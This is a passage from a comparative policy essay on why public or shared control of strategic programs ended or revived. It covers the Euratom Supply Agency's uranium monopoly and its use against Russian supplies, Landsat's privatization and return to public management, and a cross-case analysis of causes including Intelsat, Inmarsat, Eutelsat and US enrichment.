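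France did not return to the system after losing in court. In 1993 the Commission noted that France still did not submit contracts between linked companies, which covered practically its whole nuclear industry. The two sides settled the matter in June 2000 with a confidential memorandum that sets out which kinds of contract the agency signs and which it is only told about. By then France had become more cooperative, partly because it, like the agency, wanted to rely less on Russia.

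### Why could nobody amend the chapter?

The Commission first tried to bring the law closer to practice in November 1964, a month before the deadline. It proposed to drop the right of option and suspend the exclusive right in normal times, with a way to restore both in a shortage. It proposed a simpler version in 1970. Governments disagreed about whether the agency should keep its commercial rights, and the talks stopped in 1973 when new members joined. In 1979 France, which had once called the monopoly non-negotiable, asked the Council to abolish it.

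The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision adopting new provisions relating to Chapter VI* (1982) went furthest. In it, the Commission admitted the growth of "practices not in conformity with the basic rule of the system", meaning the agency's exclusive right to buy and sell. It wanted to end this monopoly and make the agency a market observer that checked contracts after companies had concluded them. The main legal safeguard would have been a ban on national restrictions on moving nuclear material within the Community.

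Members of the European Parliament objected that this favored the strongest nuclear countries and weakened European solidarity. The Commission revised the plan in 1984 to give governments more say, but the Council never discussed the new version. It needed unanimous approval, and some governments saw no urgency or did not want the Commission to be able to take them to court over security measures. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, few people wanted to argue for looser nuclear rules.

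The voting rules may explain part of this stalemate. The Commission told the Court in 1971 that a simple majority of the Council could confirm the old chapter, but that replacing it required unanimity. The other members could apparently have outvoted France and confirmed the monopoly. They did not, presumably because they did not want a strict monopoly either, and most preferred an unconfirmed chapter that everyone applied loosely to any alternative they would have had to defend.

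In 1989, the European Court of Auditors found that the Euratom Supply Agency mainly gave formal approval to contracts that others had already signed, and called the agency's position unsatisfactory. Every year until 1995, the auditors repeated their recommendation to redefine its tasks.

### The power comes back to life

From about 1989, large amounts of Soviet uranium reached Western markets at very low prices. The agency and the Commission feared that other producers would close and leave Europe dependent on a few suppliers. The agency therefore began using its signature on contracts to limit how much each power company bought from the former Soviet republics, to about a quarter of the company's natural uranium needs and 15% to 20% of its enrichment needs.

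Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, a German company with a nuclear power station, tested this policy. In November 1993 it sent the agency a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The price was low and the contract did not name a country of origin, so the agency asked where the uranium would come from. British Nuclear Fuels answered that it would probably come from Russia. On 6 January 1994 the agency signed the contract on the condition that none of the uranium came from the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS).

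Under a limit of this kind, a power company that needs 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year (an invented figure) could buy about 50 tonnes a year from the CIS. A 400-tonne contract for Russian uranium would therefore use up its allowance for eight years.

Lippe-Ems complained to the Commission, arguing that the agency had to sign any contract that met the formal requirements, much as a notary would, and that the treaty did not authorize a policy of spreading purchases among countries. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected both arguments. It held that the agency let companies negotiate as a convenience and did not give up its exclusive right by doing so.

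A lower European court agreed in 1997, accepting three reasons for refusing the contract: too much dependence on one region, a price out of line with the market, and an unfair advantage over other users. On appeal in 1999, the Court of Justice examined only the first, since any one of them was enough to justify the refusal. It found that the agency had broad discretion to block imports that would make Europe's supply less diverse.

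Lippe-Ems had a stronger case on fairness than on law. It complained that the agency had never properly announced its limits and that some users avoided the agency altogether. The Commission answered that Lippe-Ems representatives had attended a meeting about the policy, and that a company can't excuse itself by pointing to others' illegal behavior. Both answers are legally reasonable, but a company that obeyed the rules could end up paying more than one that ignored them. France was withholding many of its contracts at the time, and the Council's 1994 statement supporting the limits appeared only in confidential minutes.

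Some also disputed whether the policy was wise. Two members of the European Parliament, Jessica Larive and Madron Seligmann, had seen figures suggesting that production in the CIS really was very cheap, and thought Europe should take advantage of it. Britain and Sweden also preferred a freer market. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes the agency's caution look better than it did in 1993, although the agency's stated worry was that rival producers would go out of business, not that Russia would start a war.

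The agency had discretion, but it did not have to use it to help European producers. A Portuguese mining company, Empresa Nacional de Urânio, sued because power companies were importing uranium while its output went unsold. It lost, and the courts held in the same case that the simplified procedure was lawful. By the end of the 1990s, judges had approved both the practice that had weakened the monopoly and the agency's right to depart from that practice when it saw a reason.

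### What can the agency do about Russian fuel?

The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) replaced the 1960 rules and wrote this arrangement down. Companies negotiate freely, but a supply contract is void unless the agency signs it. Companies must tell the agency where the material comes from, and the agency may refuse a contract that could undermine the treaty's aims. If the agency finds that regular supply is in danger, it can suspend direct negotiation and return to a centralized procedure.

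These powers do not fully cover enrichment. For decades France had argued that enriching uranium is processing, which Article 75 exempts from the agency's exclusive right. The Court of Justice agreed in 2006, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) indicates. Under the 2021 rules, a company that buys enriched uranium from Russia needs the agency's signature. If it sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment and takes it back, it generally only has to notify the agency. The Commission can stop such a contract on a few technical grounds, such as a risk of losing material, but the agency cannot refuse it the way it refused the Lippe-Ems deal.

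This matters because Russia sells enrichment as well as uranium. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)440* (2025) reports that in 2024 the EU imported more than 2,800 tonnes of Russian uranium in enriched or fuel form, and that seven member states bought enriched uranium or uranium services from Russia.

On 6 May 2025 the Commission published a plan to end imports of Russian energy. The plan included restricting new contracts co-signed by the agency for Russian nuclear material. According to World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia*, the Commission intended to propose the restriction the following month, along with trade measures to make Russian enriched uranium less competitive. The EU already had an agency that could refuse to sign contracts, whereas the United States had needed a new law for its own ban in 2024.

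That advantage has not yet produced quick results. In December 2026, nineteen months after the plan, the Commission was preparing restrictions on Russian nuclear fuel, according to *Реактор риска* (Сечкин, 2026), an article in the Russian daily Izvestia. Purchases had meanwhile risen. The EU bought €163.5 million of Russian enriched uranium from January to April 2026, 7.9 times as much as a year earlier, and France accounted for €141.2 million of it, according to a Russian state media report, *Евросоюз нарастил закупки обогащенного урана из России почти в 8 раз* (Фещук, 2026). The calculation uses EU trade statistics, but it covers only four months, the year-earlier figure of about €21 million was unusually low, and a few large shipments could explain much of the increase.

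Because the agency rules on contracts only when companies sign or change them, it can prevent dependence more easily than end it. It can block a new purchase or an extension, but deliveries under contracts it has already signed can continue, so even a firm policy of refusal would work slowly.

### What is a dormant power worth?

The power that came back was the agency's power to refuse contracts, which takes the fewest resources to use, since the agency only has to withhold its signature. Using its right of option or building up stocks would take money, storage and people who know how to trade uranium, and by 2001 the agency had apparently never spent any of its capital. After decades of disuse, a right to buy is probably much harder to revive than a right to refuse contracts.

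The agency also relied on paperwork. It discovered the origin of the Lippe-Ems uranium because companies still had to send it their contracts, even in years when it approved them routinely. Where companies had stopped sending them, as in France, the agency had little to refuse. The eight-day formality that France mocked in 1971 kept the agency informed, which may have been its most useful function.

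The monopoly also had some value even when nobody enforced it. It gave the Community a legal basis for fuel agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. In 1978 the Court of Justice cited the agency's exclusive rights when it ruled that member states could not join a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft without the Community's participation. The Commission realized in 1982 that if it abolished the monopoly, it would have to write these international powers into the treaty separately.

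Forty years of applying the supply rules loosely left companies unsure which contracts were valid and gave an advantage to those whose governments ignored the rules. It is harder to show that Europe lost fuel or money as a result. In 1982 the Community held enough uranium for about four years, even without a central stockpile, and during a glut it did not need a strict monopoly to prevent shortages. The Commission also thought that applying equal access literally would have reduced competition between suppliers and discouraged buyers from making their own supplies more secure.

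Applying the agency's powers loosely may even have helped them survive. Governments that found the agency harmless had little reason to agree on abolishing it, but they might have united against it if it had regularly overruled power companies in the 1960s and 1970s. If governments had adopted the 1982 proposal, the agency could not have refused the Lippe-Ems contract under an exclusive right. The proposal allowed import controls when the market was out of balance, but the Community would first have had to decide to use them.

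## Why did the United States take Landsat back?

The United States had to pass a law to recover Landsat, whereas Euratom's agency had kept its legal powers and could start using them again without one. In 1985 the government had put a private company, EOSAT, in charge of running the satellites and selling their images. In 1992 Congress decided to return the program to public management. This was possible partly because the government had kept ownership of the satellites already in orbit.

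### Why the record matters

NASA launched the first Landsat in July 1972. Each recent Landsat passes over every point on Earth about once every 16 days, recording visible and infrared light in squares 30 meters across, roughly the size of a baseball diamond. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Agriculture uses the images to forecast harvests around the world and to calculate insurance payments for flooded crops.

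A single recent image may be enough to map a flood, but much of Landsat's value comes from comparing images taken years apart. Someone who wants to know how much of a forest has disappeared since 1985 needs an image from 1985, and if nobody took one then, it can't be taken now. The old and new sensors also have to be similar enough that a difference between the images reflects a change on the ground rather than a change of instrument.

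The record is also more useful if people can afford many images. A researcher comparing 50 places at two dates would need 100 images, which would cost $10,000 at $100 each or $400,000 at $4,000 each.

### Privatization with the satellites still in public hands

In 1979 President Carter issued a directive that recommended moving Landsat from NASA to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the weather satellites, and planning for eventual private operation. President Reagan wanted to go faster, and in March 1983 his administration proposed privatizing Landsat and the weather satellites together.

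Congress refused to privatize the weather satellites but agreed to privatize Landsat. The Congressional Research Service's *Landsat* attributes the difference partly to NOAA's clear mandate to provide weather data. No agency had an equally clear duty to observe the land. Landsat images also helped companies look for oil and minerals, so it was debatable whether the satellites mainly served public or private interests.

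The market already appeared to be small. The government raised the price of an image by 300% in 1981 to recover its operating costs, and sales fell. They fell again after another increase in 1983. Landsat's supporters backed privatization anyway, partly because they feared the Reagan administration would otherwise cancel the program.

The *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* let the government hire a company to run the satellites and sell the images at prices the company chose. The government had to keep ownership of the existing satellites and their basic data, and the final say over how the system operated. It would maintain a public archive, although the company could have the exclusive right to sell archived images for up to ten years. Public ownership would end gradually, as private satellites replaced the government's.

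The company had to offer its data to everyone on the same terms. It could not sell an image exclusively to one buyer or discount large orders by more than it saved by filling them.

The same law barred officials from trying to sell or dismantle the weather satellites. The ban applied even if a sale later seemed to be in the national interest, unless Congress repealed it first. Thirty years later, NOAA was still operating the weather satellites.

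### A subsidy that shrank

Seven companies responded when the government asked for proposals. According to *Remotely Sensed Data From Space* (1992), a paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the government chose two for negotiations and changed the rules during the process. Kodak dropped out, which left EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes Aircraft.

The government promised EOSAT $250 million toward two new satellites, Landsat 6 and Landsat 7, and the company was to add its own capital. The government also agreed to pay for the launches and for operating Landsats 4 and 5 through their expected lifetimes. But the 1984 Act did not allow the government to guarantee that it would buy data from the new satellites, and the subsidy depended on future budgets.

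The Reagan administration then decided not to provide all the money. After the administration and Congress had argued for several years, the revised contract required only Landsat 6, even though the original plan had assumed that an unbroken record would take two satellites.

### Why sales could not pay for the satellites

| Years | Usual price of an image | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | $20 to $200 | Government price, with a sharp rise in 1981 |
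| 1983–1998 | $3,000 to $4,000 | NOAA's attempt to cover costs, then EOSAT's commercial price |
| 1999–2008 | About $600 | Roughly the cost of filling an order |
| Since 2008 | Free | Government policy |

NOAA made the big price increase before EOSAT took over, to cover its costs and prepare customers for commercial prices. Making users pay for the system therefore did at least as much harm as private management did. EOSAT kept prices high, and by 1992 a digital image cost $4,400. Some scientists switched to much coarser data from a NOAA sensor.

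The equal-terms rule, which Congress had meant to protect access, probably made this worse. In a made-up example, suppose ten oil companies would each pay $4,000 for an image and 50 universities would each pay $400. A seller limited to one price would earn $40,000 by charging $4,000 or $24,000 by charging $400, so it would choose the higher price and the universities would go without. With two prices, it could serve everyone and earn $60,000. In June 1992 the House passed a bill that allowed two prices, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that they would be hard to enforce because university researchers sometimes consult for companies and companies often work for the government.

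EOSAT's main competitor was SPOT Image, which sold pictures from France's SPOT satellites. SPOT's images were sharper, while Landsat recorded more parts of the spectrum, and some customers bought both. SPOT Image must have taken some of EOSAT's sales, but it also sold ready-made maps that helped the whole market grow.

EOSAT would have struggled to finance new satellites even without this competition. Landsat 6 cost the government about $220 million. At $4,400 an image, EOSAT would have had to sell 50,000 images, or 10,000 a year for five years, to recover that sum, before covering any of its own expenses. Officials estimated that Landsat 7 would cost $880 million, including five years of operation and a new data center. Recovering that over five years at the same price would have taken 40,000 sales a year. Between 1972 and 2008, Landsat sales never exceeded 3,000 images in a month, a rate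 of 36,000 a year.

The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless called the experiment partially successful. EOSAT had cut the cost of collecting and processing images, and it earned enough to support its own work. The office also said that Landsat was a poor test of private imaging because it was designed for government needs. This is a reasonable defense of EOSAT, but the 1984 plan needed private money for the next satellites, and sales were far too low to attract it.

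### Why Congress changed its mind

By the early 1990s Landsat was "in danger of failing", as the Office of Technology Assessment put it. The government had withdrawn its support for Landsat 7, and EOSAT couldn't pay for it.

The Congressional Research Service lists four developments that helped persuade Congress to treat Landsat as a public good. The armed forces had used its images to plan operations in the Gulf War. SPOT and other foreign satellites threatened America's lead. Climate scientists increasingly wanted a long, consistent record of the Earth's surface. Federal agencies had come to doubt that companies could supply equivalent data on the scale they needed. The military's interest may have mattered most, because it brought in a department with a large budget.

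In October 1992 the *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* repealed the 1984 law. Congress found that full commercialization "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future", but kept commercialization as a long-term goal. NASA and the Defense Department would manage the program and split the cost of Landsat 7 about equally. Users would pay only the cost of filling their orders for Landsat 7 data.

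Congress had stopped trying to turn Landsat into a business, but the Act also made it easier for private companies to start their own imaging businesses. Companies that paid for their own satellites could now choose their customers and charge them different prices, as the industry had wanted. Some analysts consider this the most important step in the growth of commercial imaging in the United States.

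The transition went badly at first. Landsat 6, due for launch in 1993, never reached orbit. The earlier funding dispute had eliminated the second satellite from EOSAT's contract, so no replacement was close to ready, and Landsat 7 did not launch until 1999. Responsibility for the program also moved between several groups of agencies until 1998, when it settled with NASA and the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS). The record continued mainly because Landsat 5, launched in 1984, happened to keep working until November 2011, which no law could have guaranteed.

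### How the images became free

Congress could repeal a law more easily than it could cancel EOSAT's contract, which still gave the company the right to set prices for images from Landsats 1 to 6. The 1992 Act required officials to start negotiating with EOSAT within 30 days. If the talks had not succeeded by the end of September 1993, officials had to report to Congress on the alternatives, including ending the company's exclusive rights.

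The usual price of an image nevertheless stayed at $3,000 or more through 1998, well after public management had returned and six years after Congress had found that the cost of images was impeding research. It fell to about $600 in 1999, when the United States launched Landsat 7, a satellite whose data EOSAT had no rights to.

In 2008 the USGS announced that it would give away every image in its archive. Users downloaded nearly 1 million images in 2009, or about 80,000 a month, more than 25 times the highest monthly sales of earlier years. Total downloads passed 100 million in March 2020. Comparing downloads with sales exaggerates the effect somewhat, since people download free images more casually than they buy expensive ones, and computers had also become much better at handling them. But free access made new kinds of work practical, such as Global Forest Watch, which monitors forests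 around the world in nearly real time.

USGS researchers estimated that Landsat images provided $3.45 billion in benefits in 2017. The USGS helps run the program, so it has an interest in a high figure. But even a third of that would exceed the $857 million NASA spent on Landsat 8.

In 2019, a federal advisory group considered bringing back fees and recommended against them for standard images. It expected the fees to bring in little money and to raise costs for other federal agencies, which would have to buy the data. When the government is a heavy user of the data, charging for it mostly moves public money from one budget to another.

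### What made recovery possible, and what was lost

Public ownership helped most in returning Landsat to government control. The government already owned the working satellites, so Congress did not have to buy them back, and no private replacement existed yet. But ownership alone would not have been enough. The government also owned the uranium enrichment plants that USEC leased, and it still chose to subsidize private companies instead of enriching uranium itself again.

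The government had also kept the skills Landsat required. NASA had designed and built the first five satellites, and the 1984 Act directed it to continue research on observing the Earth from space. Government agencies still needed the images, so they were willing to pay for a satellite that the market would not finance.

Opposition was also easier to manage than it would have been if the government had sold shares in Landsat. The main private interest was EOSAT, a single company with a contract, whereas Intelsat and USEC each ended up with investors who had paid for the whole business. Even so, EOSAT's pricing rights probably took longer to undo than any other part of the old arrangement.

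Some of the losses were permanent. A company that depends on sales has little reason to record images that nobody has ordered, and the 1984 Act did not require EOSAT to keep every image in stock. One of Congress's goals for the 1992 negotiations was for the company to collect enough data for environmental researchers, so Congress presumably thought there was a shortage. It is hard to know how many images are missing as a result.

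The USGS could recover images that foreign ground stations had kept. These stations had received Landsat data since the early missions because the satellites could store little on board. In 2006 they held about 4 million images, compared with 1.9 million in the American archive. In 2010 the USGS began collecting the ones it lacked, and by the end of 2019 it had added more than 5 million.

### A second attempt at commercialization

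The US government is again trying to move Landsat toward private supply. NASA and the USGS had planned a successor called Landsat Next, three satellites that would together collect about 15 times as much data as Landsat 9. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed giving it no money in fiscal 2026 and studying cheaper options, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat, What's Next?* (2025). Cost was a reasonable concern, because a National Academies committee had said that the plan went well beyond continuing the Landsat record.

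A review team examined the options, including buying everything from companies. NASA's *Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair's Report* (2025) describes "significant and promising progress" in commercial imaging but concludes that no combination of providers yet meets all of Landsat's requirements. Commercial satellites cannot calibrate themselves to the necessary standard. The government would probably also have to combine observations made at different times by different companies' satellites, whereas Landsat records all its bands at once.

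The administration's next proposal, its fiscal 2027 budget request, includes $109 million for a phased transition to a commercial solution, with "one final Government satellite" along the way. The same request would cut NASA's spending on Earth science by 52.6%, to $1.02 billion, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). Congress decides whether to adopt these proposals.

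In July 2026, NASA invited companies to bid to build the Landsat 10 spacecraft, which it wants to launch by December 2031 (NASA, 2026). In October, it awarded the company EarthDaily $3 million to test its images against Landsat's standards (Faleti, 2026). NASA and the USGS aim to make most or all Landsat products from commercial data by 2035, according to their presentation.

This plan avoids some of the mistakes of 1984. EOSAT had to find customers for its images, whereas the government would now buy data and use it to make its own products. The Office of Technology Assessment described a similar option in 1992, but the government chose to own and operate Landsat 7, partly because that seemed a safer way to keep the record continuous. There are also more suppliers today, and Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide similar free images, though without Landsat's thermal measurements.

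But another reversal could be harder than the first. Landsat 10 has a design life of five years, so the government might have no working Landsat of its own by the late 2030s. If commercial data then proved inadequate or too expensive, the government would have to build a new satellite. Landsat 9, essentially a copy of Landsat 8, still took six and a half years from the start of development to launch.

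## Which causes recur across the cases?

Most of the reversals had several causes, and comparing the cases helps show which ones mattered. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed privatizing both Landsat and the weather satellites, but Congress agreed to privatize only Landsat. The administration believed in private ownership equally in both cases, so that belief alone can't explain the different results.

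The table rates seven possible causes: rival suppliers or cheaper substitutes, loss of the original security motive, budget pressure, belief in private ownership, slow collective decisions, managers and advisers who gain from a sale, and a leading state that changes its mind. "Decisive" means that without the cause, the reversal would probably not have happened when it did. "Contributing" means that the cause helped bring about the reversal or affected its terms. The ratings are judgments, and those for Landsat cover only the privatization of the 1980s.

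| Cause | Intelsat | Inmarsat | US enrichment | Euratom | Landsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals or substitutes | Decisive: cables and private satellites | Decisive: planned satellite phones | Contributing: foreign plants | Decisive: plentiful uranium | Absent |
| Lost security motive | Contributing, but late | Absent | Contributing: no more need for bomb material | Contributing: the feared shortage never came | Absent |
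| Budget pressure and proceeds | Minor | Minor | Contributing | Absent | Contributing: threat of cancellation |
| Belief in private ownership | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing: German preference for a freer market | Decisive |
| Slow collective decisions | Contributing | Decisive: members would not fund new services | Absent | Opposite effect: blocked formal abolition | Absent |
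| Managers and advisers who gain | Little evidence | Little evidence | Contributing | Absent | Little evidence |
| Leading state changes its mind | Decisive: United States | Contributing: United States | Not applicable | Contributing: France | Not applicable |

### Rivals and fading purposes

A rival supplier takes away customers whose payments support the organization. It also gives members an alternative, so they lose less if the organization ends. *Renegotiating the World Order*, by the political scientist Phillip Lipscy, uses this competition to explain why some international institutions accept fundamental change more readily than others, and Intelsat is one of its cases. An institution that refuses to change risks losing members who can easily go elsewhere.

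Rivals or substitutes mattered in every case except Landsat. For Euratom, the substitute was cheap uranium on the world market, which gave companies little reason to go through a central buyer. In enrichment, the United States helped create its own competitors. Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* reports that the US program stopped offering enriched uranium to allies' nuclear energy programs because it doubted it could meet demand. European customers then built centrifuge plants, which use about 90% less electricity. By 1997 the American share of the world market had fallen from a near monopoly to about a third, according to Government Executive's *Uranium, Inc*.

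France launched its first SPOT satellite in 1986, after EOSAT had already taken over Landsat, so SPOT could not have caused the privatization. Foreign competition later helped persuade Congress to return Landsat to public management. So a government can also respond to a rival by investing more.

Governments are more willing to spend money and political effort on shared or state control when it serves their security. Cowhey and Aronson, in *Great Satellite Shootout*, call Intelsat "a child of U.S. diplomacy". According to *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, the Kennedy administration chose a global system over letting companies build separate systems for the profitable routes, partly because of Cold War competition. The Cato Institute's *Intelsat Separate System Policy* later argued that protecting Intelsat made no sense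 after the Cold War, though Cato, which favors free markets, would probably have opposed the protection anyway.

The loss of a security motive only partly explains why shared or state control ended. Inmarsat's members gave up their satellites even though nobody doubted the need for distress services. The United States stopped needing its enrichment plants for bombs in the 1960s but kept the business for another three decades. It then sold the business just after enrichment had taken on a new security role, buying uranium from Russian warheads. Losing the original motive probably made a sale easier to accept without being enough to cause one.

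Intelsat was also founded because satellites were too risky for private companies, and its success helped remove that reason. Its general counsel, Donald Wear, wrote in *INTELSAT* (1995) that telecommunications was no longer a young industry that needed government patronage.

### Money, belief and advisers

*The International Monetary Fund and the Global Spread of Privatization* (Brune, Garrett and Kogut, 2004) describes budget pressure as the traditional explanation for privatization. The evidence partly supports it. *Privatisation Around the World* (Bortolotti, Fantini and Siniscalco, 2001) studied 34 countries from 1977 to 1999 and found that governments were more likely to privatize when public debt was high, the stock market worked well and a right-wing majority was in office.

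A government that sells a company gives up the company's future income, so the sale does not necessarily make the government richer. But a government short of money may prefer a known sum now to uncertain dividends later. The $1.9 billion the Treasury received for USEC equaled almost 16 years of dividends at the 1996 rate of $120 million a year.

Still, budget pressure was probably not decisive in the enrichment sale. The proceeds were only about 0.1% of federal spending in 1998, when the government ran a surplus. Budget pressure mattered even less for Intelsat, because much of the money went to companies. Katkin reports that private signatories owned about 70% of Intelsat in 2000 and government-owned signatories about 30%. With Landsat, the government mainly wanted to stop paying for the satellites, since it was unlikely to sell them for much.

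Belief in private ownership works differently, because officials who hold it think public ownership needs a special justification. According to a statement at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing on USEC, Congress had come to think by the early 1990s that the government "had no business" controlling an enterprise that sold only to private customers. This belief was probably decisive for USEC, because the government could have responded to foreign competition by subsidizing enrichment, as it does today, instead of selling the company.

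Right-wing governments may also have a political reason to privatize. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a theory in which they sell shares to middle-class voters, who then have more reason to oppose redistribution. Other studies have found a weaker link with party. *Disentangling liberalization and privatization policies* (Belloc, Nicita and Sepe) found that governments of both left and right privatized network industries in 30 rich countries. *Does privatisation reduce public deficits?* (Policy & Politics, 2019) reports no direct effect of ideology on privatization proceeds, and a stronger link between deficits and large sales under left-wing governments. The American cases do not follow party lines either. Carter, a Democrat, recommended planning for private operation of Landsat, and the Clinton administration, also Democratic, sold USEC.

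Supporters of privatization often argued by analogy. According to Government Executive (2001), advocates of selling USEC cited the successful 1987 sale of Conrail, the government's freight railway. In remarks printed in the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996), Christine Varney of the US Federal Trade Commission compared Intelsat with AT&T, the former American telephone monopoly. Both had charged uniform prices, cut them selectively when rivals appeared, and claimed that competition would endanger universal service. Varney also cited a study of Intelsat's costs which found that a satellite operator gains little from growing beyond a modest size, suggesting that several companies could compete. Supporters of privatizing Landsat had much weaker evidence, since sales of its images had fallen whenever the government raised the price.

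Belief in privatization was so widespread that its effect is hard to measure. Bortolotti and colleagues counted 2,459 privatizations in 121 countries between 1977 and 1999, worth about $1.1 trillion. Four of the five cases date from this period or just after it. Euratom's members began to loosen its monopoly in 1960, so Euratom is the best evidence that control can be undone without a worldwide wave of privatization.

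Managers and advisers can influence a sale because they produce the forecasts that officials rely on, and some of them profit if it goes ahead. According to Government Executive, the effort to sell the enrichment business got a "huge boost" when the investment bank Smith Barney estimated that a sale could raise more than $5 billion. Timbers, who later headed USEC, was then at Smith Barney and presented the estimate to Congress.

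The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* reports that the bank J.P. Morgan earned more than $12.5 million for advising USEC and that the law firm Skadden, Arps earned about $10 million or more. Both urged USEC's board to choose the share offering that its managers wanted, and the board approved it three to one, with one abstention. Harper's *Obama Nominee's Past Includes Botched Privatization of Uranium Company* (2009) reports that a federal judge later criticized the board's discussions.

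By the time of that vote, Congress and the Clinton administration already supported a sale, so the managers and advisers probably influenced how it was done more than whether it happened. But Smith Barney's estimate came before the 1992 law that created USEC and may have affected the earlier decision. The final proceeds were less than half of what it had predicted, though that doesn't mean the estimate was dishonest.

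### Slow members and changing leaders

An organization that needs the consent of many governments may be too slow to make investments that a company could make quickly. This was decisive at Inmarsat, where the members could not agree to pay for satellite phones. At Euratom, the need for unanimity instead kept governments from abolishing the monopoly. The outcomes probably differed because Inmarsat needed new capital to compete, while the Euratom Supply Agency could survive by signing contracts.

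Slow decisions make members want to turn a shared body into a company, but they also delay the sale. The OECD pointed out that any reorganization of the satellite bodies required consensus among their members, and Inmarsat's took nine years of negotiations.

A shared organization also depends on the continued support of its most important members. In both Intelsat and Euratom, the state that had most wanted the monopoly undermined it. The United States licensed satellites that competed with Intelsat's, and France traded nuclear material without going through Euratom's agency. Neither had to leave the organization to do this.

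In the enrichment and Landsat cases, a single state owned everything, so its change of mind was the reversal itself, not a cause of it. In the international cases, the leading state's change of mind must itself have had a cause. According to a 1998 U.S. Congress report, the Reagan administration developed its policy on separate satellites after companies had asked for permission to compete with Intelsat. The American change of mind was therefore partly a result of rivals and of the belief in competition, so counting it as a separate cause exaggerates how much it explains.

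### Does Eutelsat confirm the pattern?

Seventeen European countries created Eutelsat, a regional satellite organization, in 1977. Its members approved a restructuring plan in May 1999 and transferred the business to a French company on 2 July 2001, sixteen days before Intelsat made its own transfer. EUTELSAT IGO, the intergovernmental organization that remains, attributes the restructuring to growing competition in a deregulated market, which required more flexibility. Satellite Today's *EC Approves Eutelsat's Privatization, IPO By July 2003* (2000) reports that the plan included offering 30% of the shares to the public within two years. The European Commission expected this to reduce the conflict of interest for telephone companies that both owned Eutelsat and distributed its services.

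Counting Eutelsat, three satellite organizations privatized for similar reasons, but they had many of the same owners, so they are weaker evidence that those reasons matter than three independent cases would be. According to the OECD, the telephone company that represented a country in one satellite organization generally represented it in the others too. France Telecom, Telecom Italia, British Telecom and Deutsche Telekom together held 72% of the new Eutelsat company, according to Spaceflight Now's *Eutelsat sets new course as a private company*. In the mid-1990s, the same four had held about 22% of Intelsat.

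The owners had also changed. Energy Daily reports that most of Eutelsat's stakeholders were no longer state-owned and that this changed how they thought about ownership. Governments thus changed the international organizations indirectly when they privatized the national telephone companies that held stakes in them. All three organizations also faced pressure from the same industry, and the American bill of 1997 covered both Intelsat and Inmarsat, so the three privatizations are better counted as one episode than as three independent observations. Armand Musey's *Dollars And Sense* likewise treated them as a single transformation of the industry, though Musey worked for an investment bank that might have gained business from the mergers Musey predicted.

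Eutelsat privatized although the United States was not a member, so a satellite organization could privatize without the United States changing its position from within. Inmarsat and Eutelsat both privatized without having lost a Cold War mission like Intelsat's, which suggests that Intelsat might have privatized even if the Cold War had continued.

A cause that is missing from one reversal cannot be necessary for all of them, so Landsat, which had no rivals, shows that rivals are not necessary. But these cases were chosen because control came undone, so they cannot show that any cause is sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals appeared in eight out of ten arrangements that ended. If they also appeared in eight out of ten that lasted, their presence would not help predict which arrangements would end.

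Shared or state control sometimes survived similar pressures. The weather satellites stayed public under the same administration that privatized Landsat. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led counterpart of Intelsat, also faced growing competition, and in the 1990s its members made it more commercial but kept it intergovernmental.

### Which causes could serve as warnings?

Rivals usually appear well before a reversal. Private American satellites and transoceanic cables began competing with Intelsat in 1988, eleven years before its members decided to privatize it. As the competition took effect, ordinary telephone services fell from 60% of Intelsat's operating revenue in 1992 to 52% in 1994, according to OECD figures.

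A more specific warning sign is that important members start making arrangements outside the organization. West Germany signed its own uranium agreements in late 1957, before Euratom's treaty took effect. The United States approved competing satellites in principle in 1984, fifteen years before Intelsat's members chose privatization. Another sign is that members refuse to pay for new projects, as Inmarsat's members did several years before its split. These actions are probably better evidence of what members want than their official statements, because members often praise an organization while avoiding it.

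Other causes are less useful as warnings. Belief in private ownership was so common in the 1980s and 1990s that it could not have shown which organizations were in danger. Advisers' fees and expected proceeds usually become visible only once a sale is under discussion, though they can still give officials a reason to check the forecasts.

Even good warnings say little about timing. The sale of the enrichment business came 29 years after Nixon first raised the idea.

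## How often do shared arrangements end, and which have lasted?

To estimate how often these arrangements end, we also need to count the ones that lasted. Political scientists have done this for international organizations, but not for national programs like Landsat.

### How many organizations have ended?

The broadest count comes from *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), which covers organizations with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and regular meetings and budgets. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) uses a smaller sample to test which designs last. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), by the same two researchers, compares major and minor organizations. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) instead examines whether organizations that promote free trade still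 achieve anything.

| Study | Organizations | Period | What counts as the end | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 1815–2015 | Dissolution, expiry, over ten years of inactivity, merger or replacement | 39% |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150, sampled from 534 | 1815–2014 | Fewer than three members, no full meeting for ten years or no secretariat, and no successor | 24% (41% with mergers and replacements) |
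| Dijkstra and Debre | 534, including 153 major ones | 1815–2014 | Same as above | 10% of major and 33% of minor organizations |
| Gray | 70 economic organizations | 1948–2013 | No recorded activity in a given year | About 10% of yearly observations, plus 38% "zombies" |

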